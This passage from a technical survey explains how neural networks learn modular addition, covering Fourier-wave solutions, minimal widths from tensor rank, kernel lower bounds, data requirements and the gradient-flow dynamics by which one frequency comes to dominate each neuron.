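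The same arithmetic suggests why four-neuron groups become more common as p grows. Four neurons need 13% less squared weight than six to produce an equally strong useful wave. Correcting the leftover bias takes extra squared weight, but this extra becomes a smaller share of the total as p grows.

The path theorem does not cover the lookup table, because neither of its factors is an exact solution, and Tian leaves that case to future work. For p = 97, the squared weights of the lookup table add up to about 12 times those of the network with six neurons per frequency. Weight decay therefore penalizes the lookup table much more heavily, but this does not prove that gradient descent can get from one solution to the other.

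The trained networks had far more neurons than they ended up using. For p = 127, the percentages above imply that about 270 of the 512 neurons were active, close to the 254 of the 2p construction. Tian argues that the surplus helps early in training. With random Gaussian weights and a width that tends to infinity, the sums r_klm change independently, so each can approach its target without affecting the others. This theorem holds only at the start of training, and for a simplified loss without the terms from u² and v².

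### Modular addition as a three-way table

Suppose that a neuron multiplies its two inputs instead of squaring their sum. The logits are then

f_c(a, b) = Σ_j U[j, a] V[j, b] W[c, j].

The target is a three-way table, or tensor, T with p³ entries, where T[a, b, c] is 1 if c = a + b mod p and 0 otherwise. Each neuron contributes a rank-one term, which is a table whose entries are products of one number from each of three lists. Fitting the task means writing T as a sum of rank-one terms, and the smallest possible number of terms is the rank of T.

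*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) makes this translation in Fourier coordinates, where the table is diagonal, with nonzero entries only where the three frequencies are equal. The paper's loss compares the sums r_klm with this target, and the terms from u² and v² no longer occur. In this kind of network, the three-neuron factor of the worked example is already a complete solution for its frequency.

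To study training, Yarotsky and colleagues then replace the complex coefficients with independent real ones. They acknowledge that this is a different problem but assume that the main features of training stay the same. One difference is that their real diagonal table has rank p, whereas the table of modular addition has a higher rank when the weights must be real.

### The fewest terms

With complex weights, p terms are enough, one for each frequency including zero:

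T[a, b, c] = (1/p) Σ_k e^(2πik(a + b − c)/p).

A solution needs at least p terms, because with N terms every layer of the table is a combination of the same N matrices, and the p layers, one for each c, are linearly independent. *Fast structured matrix computations* (2016) obtains the same number for multiplying circulant matrices, an equivalent problem.

With real weights, the minimum number of terms for odd p is (3p − 1)/2, or 145 for p = 97. Frequency zero takes one term and every other frequency takes three. Three are enough because, as Gauss noticed, the complex product (x + iy)(x′ + iy′) can be computed from the real products xx′, yy′ and (x + y)(x′ + y′). A theorem by Alder and Strassen implies that no method can use fewer terms. *Bounds for Bilinear Complexity of Noncommutative Group Algebras* (Pospelov, 2010) states this theorem as a general lower bound for multiplication in an algebra.

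The bound also implies that an exact quadratic network needs at least 3(p − 1)/2 neurons. Subtracting averages over a and over b removes u², v² and frequency zero, so each neuron contributes only one rank-one term, which comes from its cross term 2uv.

| Network | Neurons | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Products, complex weights, minimum | p | 97 |
| Products, real weights, minimum | (3p − 1)/2 | 145 |
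| Squares, real weights, lower bound | 3(p − 1)/2 | 144 |
| Squares, groups of four and a constant neuron | 2p − 1 | 193 |
| Squares, groups of six | 3(p − 1) | 288 |
| Squares, lookup table | p² | 9,409 |

For quadratic networks, this leaves a gap between 144 and 193 neurons.

*Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (Spiizer, 2026) determines the form of the shortest solutions. Over the complex numbers, every method with only p products uses the Fourier transform. Over the real numbers, every method with the fewest products of two factors splits by frequency, with one product for frequency zero and three for each of the others. A product network of minimal width must therefore have a single frequency in each neuron, and this argument needs neither a margin nor a weight penalty. It does not apply to wider networks, which can contain mixed frequencies and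 lookup tables. Trained networks usually start with several times the minimal width, so their single-frequency neurons must result from how training selects among solutions.

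## How much data is needed, and why fixed features fail

The results on minimal width concern networks that fit the complete addition table. When a learner sees only part of the table, the number of pairs it needs to fill in the rest depends on whether its features can change during training. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a learner with fixed features needs a constant share of all pairs, however large p is. Networks with small weights need a share that shrinks as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues use this difference to explain grokking, arguing that a network starts out as a fixed-feature learner and memorizes the training pairs, then generalizes once its features change.

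### Kernel methods and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel K(x, x′) is a number that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the output for a new input x from its similarities to the n training inputs:

f(x) = λ₁K(x, x₁) + … + λ_n K(x, x_n).

Training sets the coefficients λ but does not change the kernel. Every kernel is a dot product between two lists of features, so a kernel method is a linear model on fixed features.

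One simple kernel for modular addition is the square of the number of positions in which two input pairs match. It equals 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one entry, such as (3, 4) and (3, 60), and 0 for pairs with no match. If (3, 4) is missing from the training set, the prediction for it uses only training pairs that begin with 3 or end with 4. Each logit for an unseen pair (a, b) is therefore a function of a plus a function of b, as in a network without a nonlinearity, which cannot do modular addition.

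A neural network behaves like a kernel method while its weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀. In that range, its output is approximately linear in the change of the weights:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradients at the start of training act as fixed features. Their dot product, ∇f(θ₀; x) · ∇f(θ₀; x′), is the neural tangent kernel. The kernel regime lasts as long as this kernel barely changes. In a quadratic network with independent random weights, the average tangent kernel also depends only on which entries match.

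A network in the kernel regime can still memorize its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues study both regression on the p³ triples (a, b, c), where the target is nonzero only if c is the right answer, and the usual classification of the p² pairs (a, b). For regression, they prove that the tangent kernel of a wide enough quadratic network can fit any consistent training answers. With n training points and fewer than n/(3p) neurons, it cannot fit every set of answers. Each neuron has 3p weights, so the linear model then has fewer weights than training points.

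### Learning every relabeled table at once

If we rename the residues at random, using one permutation for a, another for b and a third for c, the addition table becomes scrambled. For a network with one-hot inputs, renaming only reorders the columns of U and V and the rows of W. Independent random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and each step of gradient descent or Adam preserves the reordering. The network therefore has the same expected error on the ordinary table as on any scrambled one.

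A kernel method with this symmetry must do equally well on all the scrambled tables, using a kernel chosen before it sees any data. The proof shows by counting dimensions that no kernel can do this. We can write a table as a list of p³ numbers, with 1 where c is the right answer and 0 elsewhere, and subtract the average, 1/p, from each. Fixing any two of a, b and c and summing over the third then gives zero, so the list lies in a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions. Random renaming spreads the tables evenly over all directions in this space, so one fixed function captures, on average, at most 1/(p − 1)³ of a table's squared length. The n training points supply only n functions K(x, x_i), which together capture at most n/(p − 1)³.

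Mohamadi and colleagues state the result in nearly the same form. Compared with a predictor that always outputs zero, the expected squared error over all p³ points is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p³) e^(2/(p−1)).

The bound holds even if the learner uses the whole table to choose the coefficients λ. For p = 97, the error stays above half that of the zero predictor until the training set contains about 48% of the triples. In classification, each pair supplies p triples, so the same argument gives a threshold of about 48% of the pairs, or about 4,510 of 9,409.

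With 30% of the data, the bound on squared error is 0.683. A learner that memorized that 30% and predicted the average value everywhere else would have an error of 0.693, so by this measure a symmetric kernel method is hardly better than memorization.

Symmetry prevents generalization only when the features are fixed. It holds throughout a network's training, not only in the kernel regime, but a network that changes its features can fit them to one particular table.

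The theorem also doesn't limit accuracy, because a learner with a large squared error can still rank the right answers first. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a similar limit on accuracy but do not prove it. The matching kernel shows why accuracy is harder to bound. Every residue occurs once in each row and column of the addition table, so an answer already seen in row a or column b cannot be right for (a, b). A score that adds a function of a to a function of b can rule out such answers. For p = 97, this elimination leaves about 25 candidates on average when half the table has been seen, and only the right answer when a single entry is missing.

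### Bounds for networks with small weights

The exact quadratic network has about 12p² weights for a table of only p² pairs, so the number of weights does not explain how networks learn from less data. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore limit the size of the largest weight, the ℓ∞ norm, instead.

Mohamadi and colleagues chose this norm because of AdamW. An AdamW step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, while weight decay of strength w pulls the weight back in proportion to its size. The two balance when the weight reaches about 1/w. Xie and Li (2024), whom they cite, proved that if AdamW trains on the full dataset at every step and converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the lowest training loss among networks with no weight above 1/w. Such a point need not have the smallest possible weights. Mohamadi and colleagues' own experiments penalized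 the largest weight directly instead of using AdamW, so they did not test this connection.

For regression, suppose that a network of width N fits n random triples exactly and has no weight larger than R. Up to a constant, its squared error is then at most

R⁶N² p log³n / n.

This bound is useful only if exact networks with small weights exist, and the hand-built network of width 8p shows that they do. Its weights are at most 1. In a wider network, each neuron can be replaced by N/(8p) copies with smaller weights, which lowers R⁶ by a factor of (N/(8p))² and cancels the growth of N². So at every width above 8p, any network that fits the data with a largest weight within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an error, relative to the zero predictor, of order (p²/n) log³n.

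A lookup table needs larger weights than the cosine network. With two neurons per stored pair and the same total width, its largest weight is (s/4)^(1/3) times as large, where s is the number of stored pairs. For half the table at p = 97, that factor is about 10.6.

The classification theorem uses the margin γ after rescaling the largest weight to 1. The error is at most of order √(p/n) · (N²/γ)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The hand-built network has width N = 8p and margin γ = 4p. Any network whose width and margin are also proportional to p therefore has an error at most of order √(p^(5/3)/n).

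| Task | Data points for p = 97 | Fixed symmetric kernel: error at least half the zero predictor's below | Small-weight networks: growth rate | Growth rate at p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 912,673 triples | 437,700 (48%) | p² | 9,409 (1.0%) |
| Classification | 9,409 pairs | 4,510 (48%) | p^(5/3) | 2,050 (22%) |

The growth rates omit constants and logarithms, so the numbers in the last column are not thresholds. Even with a constant of 1, the factor log³n makes the regression bound uninformative for every possible n unless p exceeds roughly 30,000. With its constants and logarithms dropped, the classification bound would still allow a 47% error rate at p = 97 with as many training pairs as the table has entries. The theorems establish how the required share changes with p. It falls like 1/p or 1/p^(1/3) for small-weight networks, but stays constant for symmetric kernels.

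Both theorems also assume that training has reached a network with nearly the smallest weights or nearly the largest margin. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a network.

Experiments suggest that less data is needed than the constants imply. In the regression task, networks generalized from 2p^2.25 triples, which would be 6.5% of the total for p = 97. For classification, Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks with p from 113 to 613 on between 2p^1.5 and 2p^(5/3) pairs, and report that the results support the exponent 5/3. The largest of these training sets covers 41% of the table for p = 113 and 24% for p = 613. However, the range of p is too narrow to settle the exponent, since the ratio of p^(5/3) to p^1.5 grows by only a third across it.

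### Evidence for a kernel phase

To find out when features change, Mohamadi and colleagues recomputed the tangent kernel during training and measured its distance from the initial kernel. In quadratic networks and one-layer transformers trained with cross-entropy, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. In the regression task, the later change was larger by orders of magnitude.

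This distance reflects both new features and growth in the weights. Doubling all the weights of a quadratic network multiplies its tangent kernel by 16 but leaves the relative similarities between inputs unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the weights can keep growing after the network has fitted the data, so part of the late change could come from that growth rather than from new features.

Changing the starting weights gives stronger evidence because it intervenes on the supposed cause. Very small weights have to grow considerably before the network can fit anything, so the network leaves the kernel regime before it can memorize. When Mohamadi and colleagues scaled down the initial weights, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and eventually disappeared. Small initial weights also slowed training, so these networks took longer to generalize even though the delay after memorization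 was shorter.

### Sine networks

Counting weights gives a useful bound for narrow networks. Huang and Li prove that about Np training examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for training accuracy to predict test accuracy in their shared-table networks with N neurons and m operands.

Their measure of capacity is the Natarajan dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be given two candidate answers so that every combination of those answers is produced by some choice of weights. For sine networks with unbounded integer inputs, the dimension is infinite, because a single sine of adjustable frequency can split arbitrarily large sets of integers in every possible way. In modular addition, the inputs are counts between 0 and m, which keeps the dimension finite.

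Since two sine neurons can add any fixed number of operands, N can stay constant. Any sine network of constant width that fits n random examples has an error rate of order √(p/n), so the data requirement grows like p. No learner that treats all answers alike can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. After p/2 training examples, at least half of the possible answers have never occurred, and by symmetry such a learner can only guess among them. Gradient descent and Adam treat all answers alike if the output weights start out random and independent.

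Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching a 10% error rate requires 100p examples, or 9,700 for p = 97. That is more than the number of possible inputs with two operands, but only 6% of the 156,849 distinct inputs with three.

The bound covers ReLU as well as sine. Four ReLU neurons can add two numbers, so ReLU networks of constant width have the same rate for two operands. Sine's advantage in this bound comes from longer sums, for which two sine neurons are still enough. For either activation, the guarantee applies only if training finds weights that fit the data, and in Huang and Li's experiments training began to fail at the smallest widths.

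For wide networks, Huang and Li's bound uses a sine network's margin divided by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. If this ratio is at least a fixed constant and the network has at least 2p neurons, the error rate is of order p/√n at any width, so the number of examples needed rises from about p to about p². The corresponding bound for ReLU networks is larger by a factor of m^(1.5m+2.5) · 6.34^m · √m, where m is the number of operands. This factor is about 2,600 for two operands and nearly a million for three. The exponential growth again comes from the proof, and Huang and Li's trained ReLU networks had much larger margins than the proof assumes.

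These bounds therefore do not show that ReLU networks need more data. The experiments are better evidence, because sine networks consistently had higher test accuracy than ReLU networks with the same widths, training sets and optimizer settings. In wide networks with either activation, moderate weight decay raised both the normalized margin and test accuracy, while too much decay lowered accuracy.

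### Kernel machines that learn their features

A kernel method can grok modular arithmetic if it may revise its kernel. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, use Recursive Feature Machines, which repeat three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs respond to each input coordinate, and average the products of these responses over the training pairs. The result is a matrix with 2p rows and 2p columns.
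3. Reweight the inputs inside the kernel, using the square root of this matrix, and return to step 1.

With a quadratic kernel, the first round uses the matching kernel described above. For p = 61, the training error was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%.

The feature matrix changed steadily during those first rounds. The block linking a to b became circulant, meaning its entries were constant along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are the Fourier waves, so the features reflected the circular order of the residues. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared once Mallinar and colleagues sorted the residues by logarithm.

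This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers only kernels chosen before the learner sees the data. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that without this condition, any learner would count as a kernel method, because one could take its trained predictor f and define K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′).

Mallinar and colleagues also built a fixed kernel that generalizes. They transformed the one-hot inputs with a matrix made of random circulant blocks, then trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. It outperformed the machines that learned their features. This kernel avoids the bound differently. Its circulant blocks encode the circular order of the residues from the start, so it does not treat all relabelings alike. On randomly scrambled tables, the same kernel would fail on average, since the dimension count applies to every fixed kernel.

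| Learner | Features | Treats all relabelings alike | Result on modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine on one-hot inputs | Fixed | Yes | Near-zero test accuracy |
| Kernel machine on random circulant features | Fixed | No | Generalizes |
| Recursive Feature Machine | Learned | Yes | Generalizes after a delay |
| Two-layer quadratic network | Learned | Yes | Generalizes after a delay |

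The circulant transformation also helped neural networks. Quadratic networks trained on 17.5% of the table for p = 61 reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data when their inputs were transformed. Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000 passes.

With Recursive Feature Machines, accuracy and squared error also respond very differently to more training data. For p = 97, test accuracy rose sharply once the training set reached about 25% of the table, while squared error fell only gradually as the training set grew.

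Mallinar and colleagues dispute the idea that grokking is a switch from fixed to learned features. In their kernel machines, the features improved from the first rounds, while test accuracy was still near zero, so such a switch cannot explain grokking in general. In their neural networks, the similarity between the current and final feature matrices also rose almost linearly at first, although circulant structure appeared late for addition and subtraction.

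These measurements are hard to compare with those of Mohamadi and colleagues. The similarity measure ignores the overall size of the matrices, whereas the kernel distance does not, so a small early change in the right direction could change the similarity a lot and the kernel distance very little. The training methods also differed. Mallinar and colleagues used AdamW with small batches and strong weight decay, while Mohamadi and colleagues used gradient descent on the full training set with a tiny penalty. Nobody appears to have applied both measures to the same training run, which would show whether the features stay fixed while a network memorizes.

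## How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

The margin theorem describes the best network but leaves open whether training reaches it. Instead, He and colleagues follow a single neuron through the first stage of training. Their network has quadratic neurons and a shared input table, and they train it on the complete addition table with cross-entropy. All weights start very small and change by gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

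Each neuron has one list of input weights and one list of output weights. At a random start, both contain waves of every frequency:

u_a = Σ_k α_k cos(2πka/p + φ_k)

w_c = Σ_k β_k cos(2πkc/p + ψ_k)

The mismatch D_k = 2φ_k − ψ_k measures how far frequency k is from satisfying the phase condition.

### Early training raises the average margin

While the weights are tiny, all logits are close to zero and the network gives each answer a probability of about 1/p. The cross-entropy for one input pair is the logarithm of Σ_c exp(f_c), minus the logit of the right answer. For small logits, that logarithm is approximately log p plus the average logit, so

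loss ≈ log p − (right answer's logit − average logit).

Lowering the loss therefore means raising the right answer's average lead. Up to a constant factor, this lead is the quantity Morwani and colleagues bound in their margin proof.

Since this lead is a sum over neurons, the neurons do not influence one another at this stage. Summed over all p² pairs, one neuron contributes

(p²/2) Σ_k α_k² β_k cos D_k.

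This is the formula from the margin proof with equal heights for the two input waves. Each frequency has its own term, so the frequencies within a neuron do not influence one another either.

### Growth and rotation

Gradient flow moves the weights in the direction that raises this sum fastest. A wave of height α has squared length pα²/2, so its height changes at 2/p times the derivative of the sum with respect to α. Turning the wave by a small angle moves the weights by a distance proportional to α, which gives its phase a rate of 2/(pα²) times the derivative. For each frequency, leaving out the index k, the results are:

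dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dφ/dt = −2pβ sin D

dψ/dt = p(α²/β) sin D

Subtracting the last line from twice the third gives the equation for the mismatch:

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

He and colleagues obtain the same system from the gradients of the individual weights. (Their main text prints a minus sign inside the bracket, but their proofs have the correct plus sign.)

The mismatch D falls toward zero when it is between 0° and 180°, where sin D is positive, and rises toward zero when it is between −180° and 0°. A mismatch of exactly 180° stays where it is, but random phases have zero probability of starting there. If D starts more than 90° from zero, cos D is negative, so the wave shrinks until D is within 90° of zero and then grows.

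Growth and alignment reinforce each other, since a better-aligned wave grows faster and a higher wave aligns faster. Two quantities stay constant throughout, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D. If both heights start at κ and R is the factor by which β has grown, then

sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1)).

By the time β has tripled, sin D has fallen to 1/51 of its starting value, so the phases align while the weights are still small. The first constant also implies that α/β approaches √2 as the wave grows, the ratio that gives the largest contribution for a given length.

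### A race between two frequencies

Suppose a neuron contains two frequencies, both with α = β = κ. Frequency A starts with a mismatch of 30° and frequency B with 120°. In the table, times are in units of 1/(pκ) and heights are values of β in units of κ.

| Time | Mismatch of A | Height of A | Mismatch of B | Height of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 1.00 | 120° | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 9.5° | 1.29 | 66° | 0.99 |
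| 0.4 | 1.5° | 2.20 | 25° | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.3° | 3.74 | 13° | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | below 0.1° | 14.1 | 5.4° | 1.76 |

B spends the first third of the run turning and only returns to its starting height at time 0.23. A is nearly aligned by then. Once aligned, a wave grows at a rate proportional to the square of its height, which is faster than exponential growth. Under the equations, A's height becomes infinite at time 0.635, when B's height has not quite doubled. The equations stop describing a real network before that, because large logits make the output probabilities unequal.

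Starting height matters more than these two waves suggest. Doubling both heights of a wave halves the time it needs. A wave that starts at 60° therefore needs less time than one that starts at 30° if it is just over 6% higher, and a wave that starts at 120° needs to be 42% higher. With ordinary Gaussian weights, starting heights differ by much more than 6% from one frequency to another, so height should often decide which frequency dominates.

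Simulations by He and colleagues for p = 23 show both effects. Waves that started higher or better aligned grew more in the same amount of training. In a neuron with random starting weights, the winning frequency began with a comparatively large height and a small mismatch. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random start determines which frequency wins.

### What the theorems cover

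The theorems for quadratic neurons all assume the complete table and very small weights, and they cover only the early stage of training. They differ in their starting weights and in how they treat approximation errors.

One theorem shows that a single frequency persists. Each neuron starts with one random frequency, equal heights κ and random phases, where κ is small compared with N^(−1/3) for N neurons. Until the weights have grown by a constant factor, all other frequencies stay negligible compared with κ. The proof bounds the approximation errors, but it also assumes that at least one neuron stays well aligned throughout, which He and colleagues justify only informally. (The printed theorem bounds the smallest value of the other frequencies over time, which is trivially near zero; the proof bounds the largest.)

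A second theorem, on alignment, uses the same starting weights but ignores the approximation errors. The mismatch falls below a small tolerance δ in a time of order 1/(pκ), when the height is about κ(sin D(0)/δ)^(1/3). If the mismatch starts at 90°, for example, β is only 3.7 times its initial value when the mismatch reaches 0.01 radians. The stated time is too short when the mismatch starts near 180°, since a wave that starts at exactly 180° never aligns.

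The alignment theorem also implies that, across infinitely many neurons, the input phases end up uniformly distributed around the circle and each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. The neurons do not interact at this stage, so their phases remain independent. The balance between phases that Gromov found in trained networks must therefore develop later.

A corollary, which also ignores the errors, describes the competition between frequencies. Every frequency starts with the same height κ, and only the phases are random. With high probability, the frequency with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron within a time of order log p/(pκ). This bound is loose, because under the equations any wave that starts within 90° of alignment grows without bound by time 0.75/(pκ).

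The corollary assumes that all waves start at equal heights, which makes it harder to apply to real networks. For p = 97, a neuron has 48 frequencies, and the two smallest mismatches average 3.7° and 7.3°, so these two waves grow at almost the same speed. The equations imply that the faster wave has to grow about 900-fold before it is twice as high as the other, and the corollary does not establish whether the weights would still be small enough by then. Waves that start at different heights separate much sooner. If two aligned waves differ by 10% at the start, the higher one is twice as high after growing about eightfold. Random differences in starting height therefore probably have a large effect on which frequency dominates in practice.

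Neurons compete with each other in the same way. With the quadratic activation, a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow first and dominate the output, while the rest remain too small. He and colleagues report that this makes training unstable, and suggest normalized gradient descent as a remedy. Their ReLU networks did not have this problem.

### Leakage in ReLU neurons

He and colleagues prove that, for large p, one gradient step on a ReLU neuron with a single frequency k also pushes weight into multiples of k, so the neuron's frequency does not stay perfectly pure. The push at frequency rk is smaller than the push at k by a factor of order r². At frequency k, an aligned wave grows without changing phase, as in the quadratic case.

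In an experiment with p = 23, small waves appeared at the odd multiples 3k and 5k in the input weights, and at 2k and 3k in the output weights. The printed proposition has the layers the other way round and restricts the output weights to odd multiples. Direct calculation agrees with the experiment. It also shows how strong the push is:

| Multiple of k | Push on input weights, relative to k | Push on output weights, relative to k |
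|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0 | 20% |
| 3k | 60% | 9% |
| 5k | 14% | 3% |

In the input weights, the wave at 3k has the same sign as it would in a square wave. The near-square waves in some trained ReLU networks may therefore begin with leakage.

This result covers a single step from a neuron that is already pure. For other starting weights, Memana's counterexample rules out a general theorem guaranteeing a single frequency. The counterexample extends to gradient descent with a fixed step size and to smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs, but it does not cover Adam or training on small batches. Because it relies on a region where the neuron is inactive, the question remains open for activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

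### Fourier waves from data statistics

Wang and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the Fourier basis by writing the weights as waves from the outset, which a researcher who had never seen a trained network might not think to do. They start instead from statistics of the training data, which they call probability signatures.

The simplest statistic is how often each answer occurs when the first input is a. In the complete addition table, every answer occurs equally often for each a, so a alone gives no information about the answer. When the activation is smooth, such as GELU, and the weights are small, the largest terms of the gradient come from the linear part of the activation, and this uniformity removes them.

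The next statistic is the joint frequency of the second input b and the answer c for a given a. These frequencies form a p × p matrix with the entry 1/p wherever c = a + b and 0 elsewhere. For p = 3 and a = 1, the nonzero entries are at (b, c) = (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Apart from the factor 1/p, this matrix shifts a list by a places. It enters the leading part of the gradient for a neuron with input lists u and v and output list w:

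du_a/dt = C · (sum over b of v_b w_(a+b), minus its average over a) − λu_a,

where C is a positive constant, here including the factor 1/p, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

These shift matrices commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors. If shifting a list q by one place multiplies it by a number μ, then q(y + 1) = μq(y), so q(y) = μ^y q(0). After p shifts the list returns to its start, so μ^p = 1. The solutions are the complex waves e^(2πiky/p) for k = 0, 1, ..., p − 1. Each wave has a different μ, so these are the only shared eigenvectors, up to scaling.

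In these coordinates, let û, v̂ and ŵ be the complex amplitudes of the three lists at one nonzero frequency, with their phases as angles. Absorbing constants into C gives three coupled equations:

dû/dt = C ŵ conj(v̂) − λû

dv̂/dt = C ŵ conj(û) − λv̂

dŵ/dt = C û v̂ − λŵ

Here conj is the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of a phase. The first equation therefore pulls the phase of û toward φ_w − φ_v, and the third pulls the phase of ŵ toward φ_u + φ_v. Each wave's phase moves toward the value set by the other two. Without weight decay and with a shared input table, these equations reduce to those of He and colleagues, up to constant factors.

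The objection is therefore mostly about how one arrives at the Fourier basis. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so writing the weights in that form assumes nothing about training. However, the theorems on persistence and alignment assume that each neuron starts with a single wave. The data statistics give a reason to choose the Fourier basis in advance.

For smooth activations, Wang and colleagues prove that the neglected terms are third order in the weights, while the main terms are second order. Their result on dominant frequencies is for the three equations without the neglected terms, and it holds until the magnitude of any frequency becomes infinite. In simulations, the approximate gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real one.

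Another comparison covered complete training runs for p = 7, with 50 GELU neurons starting from the same weights in the real and simplified systems. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency. For those neurons, the simplified equations predicted the correct frequency 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three possible frequencies. The comparison does not explain why the other half developed no dominant frequency.

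The approximation is less reliable when the training data are incomplete or partly wrong. If a share s of the training answers is random, the expected main term is multiplied by 1 − s, and the sampling error averages to zero. However, with GELU, part of the bound on the error's typical size is proportional to the weights, while the main term is proportional to their square. For extremely small weights, the bound therefore cannot guarantee that the main term is larger than the error.

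### Weight decay as a survival threshold

In the simplest case, the three waves are aligned and have the same height A. The equations then reduce to

dA/dt = CA² − λA.

The wave grows if A starts above λ/C and shrinks to zero if it starts below. Doubling the weight decay doubles the starting height a wave needs to grow.

To treat other starting weights, Wang and colleagues write each amplitude as e^(−λt) times a new variable and replace time t with

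s = (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

In the new variables, the equations no longer contain weight decay, but the time variable s can never exceed C/λ. A frequency survives only if its waves would become infinitely high before s reaches that limit. Misaligned waves take longer to do so, and therefore need a greater starting height. For three waves that start equally high, an initial mismatch of 90° raises the required height by 21%. If no frequency in a neuron meets this condition, weight decay shrinks the whole neuron toward zero. If several do, the one whose waves would become infinite first dominates.

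In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 GELU neurons for p = 113 on 80% of the table, with 10% of the training answers replaced at random:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training answers, including the wrong ones; 0% on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly 100% on correct, wrong and test answers |
| 0.0005 | Correct on test pairs; no longer reproduces the wrong answers |
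| 0.001 | Training fails |

With suitable weight decay, most neurons shrank toward zero and a few grew. Those few had most of their power at one frequency, and their growth came mainly from the correctly labeled pairs. This is consistent with a threshold but does not test the value λ/C, because the experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, whereas the formula assumes gradient flow.

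### A prediction for XOR

The same method can suggest a basis for other operations. Wang and colleagues tried it on XOR, whose result has a 1 in each binary place where two numbers differ. For example, 5 and 3 are 101 and 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6.

For the numbers 0 to 63, the joint frequencies again form commuting matrices, whose shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard patterns. Each pattern is defined by a set of binary digit positions. Its value at a number is 1 if an even number of the digits in those positions are 1, and −1 otherwise. The value at a XOR b is the product of the values at a and b, so the patterns turn XOR into multiplication, much as complex waves turn modular addition into multiplication.

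The prediction was that each neuron trained on XOR would settle on one Hadamard pattern. During training, some neurons did come to have more than 70% of their power in a single pattern, which was the same in all three weight lists, and neurons with more concentrated power tended to have larger weights. This simulation supports the prediction but does not prove that training must end this way. The method also depends on the matrices having shared eigenvectors. When the order of an operation matters, as in combining permutations, the matrices do not all commute, so they have no complete set of shared eigenvectors.

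## From single neurons to delayed generalization

The single-neuron equations apply while all neurons are too small to affect the output. After that, the network has to distribute the frequencies across its neurons, and in a grokking experiment it has to do so while training on only part of the table. Several theories cover parts of this process.

### Which frequency comes first

*Alternating Gradient Flows* treats a network with very small starting weights as two groups of neurons. Dormant neurons have weights close to zero, while active neurons produce the output. The residual r(a, b) is the target minus the output of the active neurons. A dormant neuron with weights θ and output f_θ has the utility

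U(θ) = average over all inputs of f_θ(a, b) · r(a, b),

which measures how well the neuron would supply what is still missing. For a quadratic neuron, the length of θ grows as

d‖θ‖/dt = 3‖θ‖² U(θ/‖θ‖),

while its direction moves uphill on the utility. The neuron must grow by a large factor before it affects the output, so it has time to turn in a useful direction first. Once a neuron becomes active, the active neurons jointly minimize the loss. The residual then changes, and the remaining dormant neurons start to climb a new utility. The loss curve consists of plateaus separated by sudden drops.

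To predict an order of frequencies, the paper generalizes the input code. Residue a becomes a fixed list x shifted by a places, and so does each answer. One-hot vectors are the case in which x has a single 1. The best dormant neuron has the single-frequency shape from the margin theorem. At frequency k its utility is

√(2/27) |x̂(k)|³ / p^(3/2),

where x̂(k) is the Fourier coefficient of x. Frequencies with large coefficients therefore come first, and the waiting time for frequency k is at least proportional to 1/|x̂(k)|³. When six or more neurons of that frequency have minimized the loss, the frequency disappears from the residual and the loss has fallen by |x̂(k)|²/p.

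The test used p = 20, 18 neurons and a list x made of three cosines, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The formulas then give:

| Frequencies learned | Loss | Earliest time for the next frequency, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | – |

The trained network learned the frequencies in this order, and a numerical simulation of the two-step procedure closely matched its training curves.

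Every frequency present in x has its own local maximum of the utility, although the paper's theorem says that only the strongest frequency does. Moving a small share s of a neuron's squared length to another frequency lowers the utility by an amount proportional to s and raises it only by an amount proportional to s^(3/2). This hardly matters in the experiment, where frequency 1 has eight times the utility of frequency 3. If both waves are aligned, frequency 1 wins whenever it starts with more than 1/65 of their combined squared length. With one-hot inputs, every coefficient equals 1, so all frequencies tie and the theory predicts no order. The random start then determines which one wins, as in the lottery ticket mechanism.

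The analysis assumes squared error, the complete table and groups of neurons that become active together. The paper proves that its procedure converges to gradient flow, but gives this proof only for a simpler linear model.

### Infinitely wide networks and explicit solutions

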